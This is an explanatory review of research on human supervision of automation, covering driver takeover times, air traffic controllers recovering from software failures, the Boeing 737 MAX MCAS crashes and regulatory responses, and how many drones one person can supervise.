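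Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more basic problem, which is that a plant's degree of automation may be hard to define. In one of their older experiments, experts had classified six realistic plant scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce this classification from the plant's records by counting automatic controllers, protection systems and programs, how long each was active, and how much operators did manually. They could get almost any classification by changing the formula. A real plant has hundreds of automatic devices that do different things at different times, so the plant as a whole may have no single degree of automation. The lumberjack effect is easier to apply to one aid used for one task.

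In another study, Jamieson and Skraaning looked for out-of-the-loop episodes when unfamiliar automation ran a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Operators stepped in when systems failed. Screening flagged 17 probable episodes and 127 cases in which operators seemed to be in the loop. After experts reviewed the 17 episodes, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. These crews had a reason to stay involved because the automation needed their support during the run.

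### What drivers do with the attention they save

In driving, the same automation can raise or lower situation awareness. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) reviews studies of adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and the distance to the car ahead, and highly automated driving, which also steers.

On a scale from 0 to 100, drivers rated their workload at 43.5 on average when driving manually, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control and 22.7 in a highly automated car. They used much of the spare capacity for other tasks. Compared with manual driving, they completed 12 per cent more tasks on a display inside the car with adaptive cruise control and 161 per cent more in a highly automated car.

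Both systems could improve situation awareness when drivers were told or had a reason to detect objects around them. When drivers were busy with other tasks, awareness was worse than in manual driving. A driver who no longer has to steer can look further down the road or read a message, so automation alone doesn't determine how aware the driver is.

Vasta and Biondi's review of partial automation covers 1,482 drivers and includes many studies on real roads. It found no overall difference in workload between partial automation and manual driving, perhaps because supervising the system also takes effort. But drivers looked away from the road more when using partial automation, by about half a standard deviation. Partial automation may therefore shift drivers' attention even when it doesn't reduce their workload.

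Drivers can look away from the road without losing awareness. The largest increase was in glances at the instrument panel, where a driver may be checking what the automation is doing. In one simulator study, drivers with partial automation spent more time looking at cues that helped them anticipate what other traffic would do. The review did not measure awareness directly, so it can't show how often drivers' glances helped them stay aware.

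In simulators, drivers did considerably more non-driving tasks with the automation on (an increase of 0.76 standard deviations), but this figure comes from only three groups of drivers. On real roads, the increase was 0.11 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Drivers in a simulator can't have a real crash, and many drivers in the road studies had an experimenter in the car, so neither setting shows what people do alone on a familiar commute.

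Experience with the system may matter more than either figure suggests. In two road studies, drivers already familiar with partial automation gave more attention to other tasks when it was on. In another, drivers handled their phones more with the automation on, but only in the second part of the study period. This pattern fits the earlier account of complacency, and a short experiment with first-time users could easily miss it.

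These findings also limit what passive processing can explain. It may explain why someone can watch an automated task closely and still not understand it. But a driver reading a phone isn't looking at the road, and giving that driver more decisions to make would help mainly by bringing their eyes back to it.

### Asking questions to keep people engaged

If lost awareness slows people down, keeping them aware while the automation runs should help them take over. *Situation Awareness Prompts* (Kim, Borst and Mulder, 2022) describes a tool built at Delft University of Technology that tries to keep controllers aware by asking them the kind of questions researchers normally use to measure awareness.

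Eight staff and students, none of them professional controllers, watched software run a simplified sector with about 12 aircraft in view. About every 100 seconds, a yes-or-no question appeared beside the radar display, and participants had 30 seconds to answer. In some runs the questions were about perception and comprehension, such as whether a certain aircraft was a heavy type. In others they were about comprehension and projection, such as whether one aircraft would have to overtake another to avoid a conflict with a third. After 7 or 29 minutes, an alarm sounded, the automation stopped and the participants had to take over.

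Workload rose sharply after the failure, but the rise was smaller when people had been answering the harder questions, especially after the long wait. The kind of question made no significant difference to how well they controlled the traffic, as measured by how far apart they kept the aircraft, how long collision alerts lasted and how many instructions they gave. All aircraft stayed safely apart in every run, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit.

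The experiment had no condition without questions, so it can't show that asking questions is better than asking none. The harder questions took longer to answer, and participants said that some were unclear and that they guessed. Because the alarm signalled the failure, the experiment tested only whether people could take over, not whether they would have noticed that the software had stopped.

Answering questions can also distract people from the work the questions are meant to support. Participants who had experienced an early failure found the tool more useful but also more annoying, probably because they were trying to watch the automation while answering questions. Kim and colleagues doubt that the tool would suit working controllers and suggest using it in training instead. They also note that answering questions gives people no practice controlling traffic, so a controller could know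 where every aircraft was and still be slow to move them.

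## Taking back control when automation fails or hands over

A person may have to take over from automation with or without a warning. In a silent failure, the automation does part of its job wrongly or not at all, without any sign that it has failed. For example, if an air traffic controller's software fails to detect that two aircraft are converging, the controller has to notice it without help. In an announced handover, the automation signals the person to take control, as when a self-driving car beeps because it can't handle the roadworks ahead.

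### From noticing to acting

Whether automation fails or hands over control, the person has to notice that something needs doing, understand the situation, decide what to do and start doing it. A beep speeds up noticing but not the other steps.

Return-to-manual performance is how quickly and accurately a person does a task after the automation that did it has failed. For cars, researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the vehicle's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input. Both matter only in relation to the time budget, which is the time between the request or failure and the moment when it is too late to act. Since the action itself takes time, a person succeeds only if

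time to notice, understand and decide + time for the action to take effect ≤ time budget

Suppose conflict software fails to detect that two aircraft will come too close in 120 seconds, and one of them needs 60 seconds to climb clear. The controller has 60 seconds to find the conflict and give the instruction. A controller who looks over the whole sector once every three minutes will look within those 60 seconds in only a third of such cases. If the aircraft were five minutes from conflict instead of two, the same controller would have four minutes and would catch every such conflict.

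### When the failure is silent

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested how the degree of automation affects recovery from silent failures. Each of 204 students controlled simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions, with about eight aircraft in the sector at a time. For half the students, software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the students had to judge each one and intervene if necessary. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher.

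Both versions handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly (80 per cent reliability) and missed the same six. The display kept showing that the automation was active.

When the software missed a conflict, students whose software resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to fix it than students whose software highlighted them. The groups did not differ reliably in how many missed conflicts they fixed (p = 0.14). The delay was 0.46 standard deviations. If response times followed a normal curve, a randomly chosen student from the highlighting group would be faster than one from the other group about 63 per cent of the time.

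This fits the lumberjack effect, in which people with more automation do worse when it fails. Students who had to judge highlighted pairs were already comparing flight paths, so they were probably more likely to spot a pair without a highlight. But Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so their result can't show why the students were slower. They also had no group without automation, so they couldn't measure how much either aid slowed people.

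Students with highlighting also intervened more often in pairs that would have passed safely. They may have needed less evidence before acting, which would explain some of their speed.

The experiment is a mild test of recovery because the software kept handling the other conflicts. A student had to fix only one pair of aircraft, whereas a controller whose system stops altogether has to take over the whole sector. The experiment may also understate the problem because its software missed one conflict in five, which gave the students good reason to keep looking. Professional software fails much less often, so controllers have less reason to do so.

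In *Reducing the costs of automation failure by providing voluntary automation checking tools*, Bowden, Long and Loft (2024) keep the automation and give people a tool for checking it when they choose. These checks can take little time. In the simulation by Griffiths and colleagues, the conflict-resolution software left 24 close pairs alone, of which 6 were real conflicts and 18 would pass safely. If each check took 5 seconds, checking all 24 would take two minutes out of an hour and a half, and one check in four would find a conflict.

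A checking tool speeds up understanding, but someone must first pick out the pairs of converging aircraft to check. A controller who has stopped watching for them has no reason to use the tool. A designer could have the system prompt the check, but this would add another interruption.

### Can a person's state predict the response?

The same student often handled one failure well and the next one badly. Differences within students accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in whether they fixed a missed conflict and 85 per cent of the variation in how long they took. Some conflicts were presumably harder to see than others, but if the student's state at the time also mattered, software could detect when a student was likely to respond poorly and adjust the work before a failure occurred.

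To test this, Griffiths and colleagues paused the task every three minutes and had students rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. They checked whether the ratings from the two pauses before each failure predicted the response to it.

Students were less likely to fix a missed conflict when they rated their workload or fatigue above their own average, and more likely when they rated their trust above it. For a student who normally fixes 80 per cent of missed conflicts, the study's estimates suggest that one extra point of workload would lower this to about 70 per cent and one extra point of fatigue to about 74 per cent, while one extra point of trust would raise it to about 84 per cent. None of the ratings predicted speed when the team analysed both groups together.

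These results differ from those of the group's 2022 study, which used the same conflict-resolving software with another 102 students. In that study, rising trust slowed students down, by almost 10 seconds per point among those who trusted the software most. Students who were generally not very tired became about 5 seconds faster with each point of added fatigue. Neither finding replicated in 2025. Workload had made no difference in 2022 but predicted more missed conflicts in 2025.

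Some of these findings may be due to chance. The main analysis tested 24 effects, three for each combination of four ratings and two outcomes. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one would look significant even if none were real. The effect of workload on accuracy is the most believable because it was large and appeared in both groups.

Even with a good predictor, it would be unclear what the software should do when a controller is overloaded. Taking over more of the work reduces the load, but the controller may respond more slowly if the automation fails. Handing work back keeps the controller involved but adds to the overload. Postponing less urgent tasks, if there are any, avoids this dilemma.

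Frequent ratings would also be a nuisance in real work, so researchers are looking for measures that don't require people to answer questions. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 20 professional controllers, 17 of whom gave usable data. The controllers worked for eight minutes with extensive automation, eight with ordinary tools, and eight with automation that malfunctioned, for example by marking a conflict as managed without resolving it. The team used the recordings to measure workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort, and estimated how strongly each measure predicted the others from moment to moment. Controllers performed better when these links between measures were denser.

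However, the performance score was odd. It divided an expert's rating of the controller by the controller's self-rating, then multiplied the result by how fast the controller answered the rating question. If two controllers answered equally fast, one who modestly chose 2 when the expert gave 4 out of 5 would score twice as high as one whose expert rating and self-rating were both 5. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether brain signals can predict who will catch a malfunction.

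### How long drivers take after a request

Most research on announced handovers concerns conditionally automated cars, which drive themselves in certain conditions and let the driver do something else, but alert the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers and treats the driver's first conscious input as the moment of takeover. Researchers usually define that input as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent. Others measure to the moment the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, which can give a shorter takeover time for the same driver.

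An earlier meta-analysis of 520 takeover conditions, cited in the review, found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. Liang and colleagues calculate a shorter overall mean of 1.14 seconds from four manufacturers' real-road records of 1,143 takeovers, with the manufacturers' means ranging from 0.83 to 3.10. Manufacturers' records of this kind come largely from test drivers, whose job is to watch the road and be ready to intervene, so the shorter mean does not show that ordinary drivers are faster on real roads.

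How quickly drivers take back control depends as much on the situation as on the driver. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Talking on the phone added between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds. Older drivers were no slower in that experiment, but in another, where drivers were reading, they took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers took 3.61.

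*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) finds that complex tasks generally lengthen takeovers and that experience with automated driving shortens them. Having nothing to do can also slow drivers down. After a long spell of passive watching, a moderately engaging task may bring takeover times back to normal. A rule that drivers must do nothing but monitor could therefore slow takeovers on a long, dull journey. The review also notes that most prediction models are built from simulator data, so they may not work on real roads.

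### The slow tail

Like other response times, takeover times have a long tail of slow cases. If their median is 2.4 seconds and their logarithms follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the times have a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of about 1.45 seconds. The mean is the same as in the meta-analysis, and the standard deviation is in line with many of the experiments.

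In this example, 5 per cent of drivers need more than 5.5 seconds and 1.6 per cent need more than 7 seconds. An engineer who knew only the mean and standard deviation and assumed a symmetrical curve would expect only 0.16 per cent to need more than 7 seconds, a tenth of the correct figure. The tail could be longer on real roads, because simulator studies rarely include drivers who have fallen asleep.

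### How large should the time budget be?

Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take back control. According to the review, this may be too little for most drivers in real takeovers, and researchers recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. The right budget also depends on speed. A car covers about 156 metres in 7 seconds at 80 kilometres an hour and about 253 metres at 130, so a longer budget requires the car to detect the problem from further away.

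Liang and colleagues propose that a car should set the budget separately for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. They calculate an average buffer of 6.0 seconds from the recommendations in earlier experiments, on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

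The evidence for that figure is weak. In eight of the eleven experiments listed, the recommended time budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Finding that 7 seconds works better than 4 does not show that 7 is enough. The average buffer therefore partly reflects which budgets the researchers chose to test.

The formula is also partly circular, because people tend to take longer when they have more time. In an experiment by Shahini and colleagues, mean takeover time rose from 2.05 seconds with a 5-second time budget to 2.60 seconds with a 10-second one. Drivers use some of the extra time to look around before they act. Takeover times measured under a tight budget show how fast drivers can respond under pressure, but drivers may need longer to respond well.

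Giving drivers more time to take over may not always be better. Liang and colleagues propose an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as that time increases and then slowly decline. Drivers overreact or crash when they have too little time, but if they have far too much, they may mistake the takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it, which resembles the cry-wolf effect.

Nobody has yet measured the proposed inverted U. Under the proposal, safety stays high after the peak, and the decline comes mostly from inefficiency and a worse driver experience. The position of the peak therefore depends on how much weight one gives to comfort relative to safety. It may also differ between people, since older participants in one of the reviewed experiments preferred 45 seconds to 15. A designer who cares mainly about crashes has little reason to avoid a long time budget, unless drivers start to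 ignore the requests.

### Why a fast takeover may be a poor one

Takeover time ends at the driver's first input, whether or not that input is appropriate. For example, two drivers travelling at 100 kilometres an hour might each receive a takeover request 7 seconds before reaching an obstacle. One brakes hard, with a takeover time of 1.5 seconds. The other checks the mirrors and steers into the next lane, with a takeover time of 3 seconds, 4 seconds before the car would have reached the obstacle.

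The first driver has the better takeover time but may cause a collision. If the first driver's car slows at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 48 metres. A car following 1.5 seconds behind has those 48 metres plus the 42-metre gap between the cars, or 90 metres, in which to stop. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 106 metres and hits the car in front.

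Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, therefore argue that researchers should also measure safety margins and how well the driver stabilises the car. Their own experiment added a peppermint scent to the usual beep, and in a pilot test people noticed the scent about 3 seconds after the experimenter sprayed it. A researcher who starts timing when the system issues a signal may therefore include time in which the driver could not yet have perceived it.

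### Does awareness make takeovers faster?

If drivers are slow because they have lost track of the road, those with better situation awareness should take over sooner. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulator with 57 drivers and 466 usable takeovers. The drivers did a memory task while the car drove itself. Seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash ahead, it beeped, and the drivers had to take control and change lanes.

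The researchers tried to predict each driver's times from their age, experience and driving style. They then added measures of situation awareness, spare capacity, or both. Spare capacity here means how able drivers felt to handle the takeover, minus how demanding they found it. The table shows how much each addition reduced the prediction error.

| | Awareness added | Spare capacity added | Both added |
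|---|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button for manual control | 9% | 3% (not significant) | 10% |
| Time to look back at the road | 10% | 1% (not significant) | 10% |
| Takeover time | 6% | 12% | 14% |

Drivers with better awareness pressed the button and looked at the road sooner. Awareness also improved the prediction of takeover time when the researchers added it alone, but not significantly once they had included spare capacity. Noticing and reorienting thus seem to depend on how alert the driver is beforehand, while a deliberate response seems to depend more on whether the driver can cope with the situation.

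The two measures overlap too much to separate cleanly. The awareness score included drivers' ratings of their spare attention, which is close to spare capacity, and of their alertness before the request. Alertness was the best predictor of how soon they pressed the button, but a driver can be alert without knowing where the other cars are.

Drivers also gave ratings after each takeover, so a slow takeover may have lowered the rating rather than the reverse. The study supports a distinction between quick reflexes and considered responses better than it supports the claim that spare capacity causes fast takeovers.

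### Legal time budgets

Regulation 157 (United Nations, 2020) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive in place of the driver. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties. When the system requests a takeover, it must switch off any built-in displays that the driver was using for other activities. If the driver does not respond, the car must be able to stop by itself. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request begins before starting this minimal risk manoeuvre, but it may start at once after a severe fault.

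In the skewed example above, 1.6 per cent of drivers would need more than 7 seconds and about 0.2 per cent would need more than 10. The fallback when a driver fails to act matters more than the extra 3 seconds. In a typical experiment, the car hits an obstacle. Under the regulation, it should slow to a stop, which is much safer, although a stationary car on a motorway is still a danger.

The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) lists amendments, in force since January 2023, that allow lane changes and speeds up to 130 kilometres an hour. In 10 seconds a car covers 167 metres at the old limit and 361 metres at the new one, so the system must detect problems much farther ahead to keep the same time budget.

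Britain uses the same standard. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, describes cars approved under Regulation 157 as performing the driving task instead of the driver on motorway-type roads.

Separate United Nations rules cover driver assistance systems and leave the driver responsible throughout. The driver is supposed to supervise constantly and step in whenever necessary, with or without a request. The driver may have only as much time to respond as the traffic allows, and must also detect failures that trigger no warning. Two cars that feel similar on a motorway can therefore place very different demands on their drivers.

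A time budget also affects who is to blame after a crash. Liang and colleagues expect manufacturers to argue that a driver who had ample time to take over was negligent, and drivers to reply that generous budgets had made them complacent. Courts would depend on the car's records of when it issued the takeover request and what the driver did.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when a safety assessment relies on a fast and correct human response. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 157. In both, the automation kept acting on false data rather than stopping or handing over control.

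The automation was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software Boeing added to improve the aircraft's handling when its nose was high. It used sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a high reading from one sensor was enough to activate it. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again 5 seconds later.

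The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had assessed this danger. According to the report, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and immediately counter it. Boeing also assumed that, if the movement continued, pilots would treat it as a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure, which includes cutting electrical power to the stabiliser's motor. Federal Aviation Administration guidance permitted these assumptions.

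Boeing's simulator tests in effect measured how pilots responded to one clear signal, the movement of the stabiliser. They did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause that movement, or the other warnings that the same fault would set off.

From around take-off, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. MCAS started after the crews had retracted the flaps. By then they already had these other problems to diagnose, each with its own checklist.

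Three crews met this fault, and each responded differently:

- On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew countered several nose-down movements before noticing the pattern. The captain cut the power, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again. They finished the flight by adjusting the stabiliser by hand.
- On flight 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes or so, about once every 18 seconds. The crew countered it each time, but did not fully counter the last few movements.
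- On flight 302, the crew discussed the cutoff switches and used them after the second movement. The stabiliser was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. Shortly before the crash, the flight data suggest that the power was on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

The crew of flight 610 corrected each movement quickly but were slow to identify the cause, if they identified it at all, and their corrections did not remove it. Their response might have seemed good to someone who measured only the time from each movement to the pilots' correction. The crew of flight 302 took the step that Boeing expected, but by then the aircraft was so badly out of trim that the step was no longer enough.

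The assumptions mattered because they determined how much protection the design needed. Boeing classified unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", on the basis that pilots would respond in time. The effect of that judgement is easy to see if *f* is the rate at which the fault occurs and *q* is the chance that a crew responds correctly in time:

accident rate = *f* × (1 − *q*)

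If *q* falls from 99.9 to 90 per cent, accidents become 100 times as frequent, even though the equipment is just as reliable. Because the effect is so large, any value used for *q* needs evidence at least as good as the evidence for the hardware's reliability.

The crashes do not show that the crews were unusually weak. The NTSB notes that design, training and experience all affect how pilots respond, and that designers should limit the consequences of human error. In testimony to the US Congress, Endsley also pointed to problems in the cockpit's design and the process that produced it.

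### What changed afterwards

The FAA first responded nine days after the Lion Air crash and four months before the Ethiopian one. Its emergency directive described the signs of a false sensor reading and told pilots to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave power to the stabiliser off for the rest of the flight. The directive addressed what pilots should do, but they still had to recognise the fault among the same competing warnings.

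In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, which come down to four requests:

- Make Boeing, and the makers of other large aircraft, consider every warning that could accompany a fault when they assume a quick response from pilots, and improve designs, procedures or training where necessary.
- Tell regulators in other countries about the problem.
- Develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses, and write them into the certification rules.
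- Set standards for cockpit systems that help pilots identify the main failure and the most urgent action, and then require such systems.

The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after requiring changes to the aircraft and to pilot training. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose is too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Crews also have to practise the relevant failures in a simulator. The European regulator cleared the aircraft in January 2021 and also let crews silence a false stall warning so that the shaking column would not distract them.

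These changes reduce both *f* and the harm from a slow response. A single bad sensor no longer triggers MCAS, and a crew that takes a minute to understand the problem no longer has to counter repeated MCAS movements. The changes do not include the general test that the NTSB asked for, which would measure how long ordinary crews take to find the cause of a fault when several warnings start at once, before an aircraft enters service.

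## Supervising many automated systems at once

An air traffic controller can look after fifteen aircraft because pilots and autopilots do the flying. The engineer Thomas Sheridan used the term supervisory control for overseeing automated systems in this way. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) divides the work into five functions. The supervisor plans a task, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes when the plan is complete or the computer needs help, and learns from the result. Much of this takes only occasional attention, so one person can supervise several systems, but this becomes difficult when two or more need help at the same time.

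### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. She reasoned that designers automate what they can and leave the other tasks to people, including rare emergencies. The best counterargument is that a machine can sometimes make itself safe without human help. Under Regulation 157, for example, a car must be able to stop by itself if the driver doesn't take over, but an aircraft can't stop in flight.

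Bainbridge adds that people who no longer do the routine work lose the practice they need for an emergency. Airlines can address this with simulator training, which 737 MAX crews now need for the relevant failures. But simulators cover only failures that someone has imagined, and an occasional hour of manual work mostly gives practice with ordinary cases.

Her last premise is that monitoring is exhausting. Software can do the monitoring and sound an alarm, but someone still has to catch the failures the alarm misses.

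A system can be worth automating even if all three premises are true of it. Suppose a person working by hand deals with 1,000 problems a year and gets 5 wrong. Automation then handles 990 of them without error and leaves the 10 hardest. If the person, now out of practice, gets 2 of those 10 wrong, their error rate rises from 0.5 to 20 per cent, but the number of errors falls from 5 to 2. This does not contradict Bainbridge's conclusion that operators of automated systems need more training because their few interventions are crucial.

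### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

People can work through only one complex problem at a time, so systems that need a supervisor's help form a queue. The length of the queue depends on neglect time, which is how long a system runs acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the supervisor needs to check on the system, solve any problem and give it new instructions.

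The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich used these quantities to estimate fan-out, the number of systems that one person can supervise:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone flies acceptably on its own for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. During those 60 seconds, the supervisor has time to help six others, so fan-out is 60 / 10 + 1 = 7.

This works only if the drones need help in perfect rotation. In practice some of them have to wait, and Mitchell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of waiting:

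- A drone waits during an interaction, while the supervisor works out what to do.
- It waits in the queue while the supervisor helps another drone.
- It waits because the supervisor has lost situation awareness and doesn't know that it needs help.

Interaction time already covers the wait while the supervisor works on the problem, so the corrected formula adds only the time lost to the queue and to poor awareness:

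fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + queue wait + awareness wait) + 1

If these waits add 10 seconds to each interaction, fan-out falls to 60 / 20 + 1 = 4.

The correction treats all waiting as if it used up the supervisor's time, but while one drone waits in a queue, the supervisor is helping another. With four drones on an 80-second cycle, the supervisor is busy for only 40 seconds of each cycle. The corrected figure is therefore better understood as a cautious limit than as the most drones a person could serve. It does agree with a rule of thumb that Mitchell and colleagues cite, that supervisors should spend no more than 70 per cent of their time on interactions. Seventy per cent of seven drones is 4.9, which again allows four.

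### What the formula leaves out

Averages conceal how often requests for help bunch together. Suppose neglect and interaction times still average 60 and 10 seconds but vary at random, following the exponential distribution that queueing theory commonly uses. The theory then gives these results:

| | Four drones | Seven drones |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time the supervisor is busy | 53% | 81% |
| Average wait in the queue | 5 s | 16 s |
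| Share of time with at least one drone waiting | 22% | 60% |

Spare time is a poor sign that a supervisor could take on more systems. With seven drones, the supervisor is idle for almost a fifth of the time, yet a drone that needs help still waits 16 seconds on average.

Even this calculation assumes that the drones get into trouble independently. A storm or a lost radio link may affect all of them at once. If the supervisor spends 10 seconds on each, the last of four drones waits 30 seconds and the last of seven waits 60. If every drone needs attention within 25 seconds, the supervisor can reach at most three in time. When emergencies share a cause, the safe number of drones depends on the time budget, and a longer neglect time doesn't raise it.

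The formula also puts no upper limit on the number of systems. A neglect time of one hour would allow 361 systems, but nobody could remember what 361 systems were doing. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe an experiment in which people supervised simulated Tomahawk missiles that needed no help to fly. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. A supervisor who returns to a system after a long absence needs extra time to work out what has changed, so interaction time probably grows with the number of systems.

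### Four aircraft and rising automation

Mitchell and colleagues tested how automation changes waiting times. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated armed drones that had to destroy targets on a schedule. Three people worked with each level of automation:

| Level | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in tables |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as coloured timelines |
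| Active | Also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested which targets to delay |
| Super active | Drew the timelines, and armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds |

Each participant did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes, such as a new target or a drone failure, and one with 13. The level of automation made no significant difference to scores in the quieter session. In the busier one, participants with the active level scored lowest, and significantly lower than those with the super active level.

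This surprised the researchers, because the active level was supposed to help people plan ahead. The highlighted periods led users to try to fix the whole schedule, and they kept requesting delays for distant targets while drones that needed immediate help waited. In terms of the formula, the aid lengthened interactions without extending neglect time. People with the manual tables made only short-term changes, which served them reasonably well.

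Lost situation awareness accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. Queueing accounted for only 5 and 11 per cent, respectively. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the need to stay aware of events will set a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise.

The researchers' way of classifying waits probably exaggerates the role of awareness. They counted a wait as queueing only if the person turned to the drone soon after finishing with another. If the person was not working on the drone and didn't turn to it promptly, they counted the wait as lost awareness, even if the person knew the drone was waiting and had decided to leave it. Waiting from lost awareness had a correlation of −0.89 with performance scores, but partly because a missed target both added 30 seconds of waiting and lowered the person's score. Participants'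 answers to questions during the task could have provided an independent measure of awareness, but they disagreed with the observers' ratings, and the researchers dropped them.

The study's summary also links the super active level to more mistaken attacks on targets that commanders had taken off the list. But only eight such attacks occurred in the whole experiment, and their number did not differ significantly between levels.

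### Time to veto

When an automated system acts unless its supervisor vetoes the action in time, the action goes ahead if the supervisor is busy elsewhere. In the automatic mode of the Patriot air defence system, according to Cummings and colleagues, operators had about 15 seconds to reject a launch. Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in 2003. Cummings and colleagues judge that 15 seconds was too short to deal with the radar's known false targets and establish whether an aircraft was friendly. If two launches come up together and the operator takes 10 seconds to check one, only about 5 seconds remain for the other.

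People may not use a veto as designers expect. Mitchell and colleagues describe an experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which software announced what it would do to a drone and then did it unless the person objected. This was meant to save participants a step, but they consistently carried out the proposed action themselves before the software could. Shorter time limits raised their workload and lowered their performance.

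### Help that switches on when a person falls behind

Adaptive automation changes how much an aid does according to the situation or the operator's state. The difficulty is choosing what should trigger the change. Cummings and colleagues point out that a trigger based on events, such as the start of an attack, works only for events that designers foresaw, and is the same for every operator. Signals from the brain or body reflect the individual, but they are noisy and vary greatly between people.

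In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) used the person's performance as the trigger for adaptive automation. Sixteen people supervised a simulated drone and a ground vehicle in five-minute missions. They identified targets from the drone, dealt with obstacles in the ground vehicle's path and answered radio messages. They also had to press a key whenever they noticed a map symbol had moved.

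In some missions, software took over target identification halfway through. In others, it did so only if the person had noticed fewer than two of the four movements up to that point. The table shows results for the second half of the missions, except for workload, which people rated at the end.

| | No help | Help in every mission | Help only after poor detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
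| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Automatic target identification clearly helped. Parasuraman and colleagues also conclude that adapting it to the person helped further, since people noticed about a third more movements and reported less workload than when everyone got help. The further gain in situation awareness was not significant.

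However, the two kinds of help were almost the same in practice. The software switched on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same moment as in the missions where everyone got help. Choosing whom to help can hardly explain a difference of 15 percentage points when nearly everyone was chosen. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the aid helps, but only weak evidence that adapting it helps further. A better test would use a threshold that about half the participants reached.

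Four movements are also a small sample for judging someone. A person with a 50 per cent chance of noticing each one would notice fewer than two, and so trigger the aid, 31 per cent of the time.

### Feeling where the danger is

A supervisor who has lost track of a vehicle needs to know that it is in trouble and where the danger is. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a vibrating vest could provide this information. Eighteen people watched a self-driving car surrounded by eight vehicles, or a drone with fourteen other drones above, below and beside it. Up to three of the surrounding vehicles or drones then converged on the one being supervised. Participants used camera views alone, the vest alone with the screens off, or both together.

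People rated their workload about 18 per cent higher, and their situation awareness lower, for the drone than for the car. The number of vehicles is therefore an incomplete measure of a supervisor's job, since someone who can manage four cars may not be able to manage four drones. The vest raised people's ratings of their situation awareness without significantly changing their workload ratings, with or without the screens.

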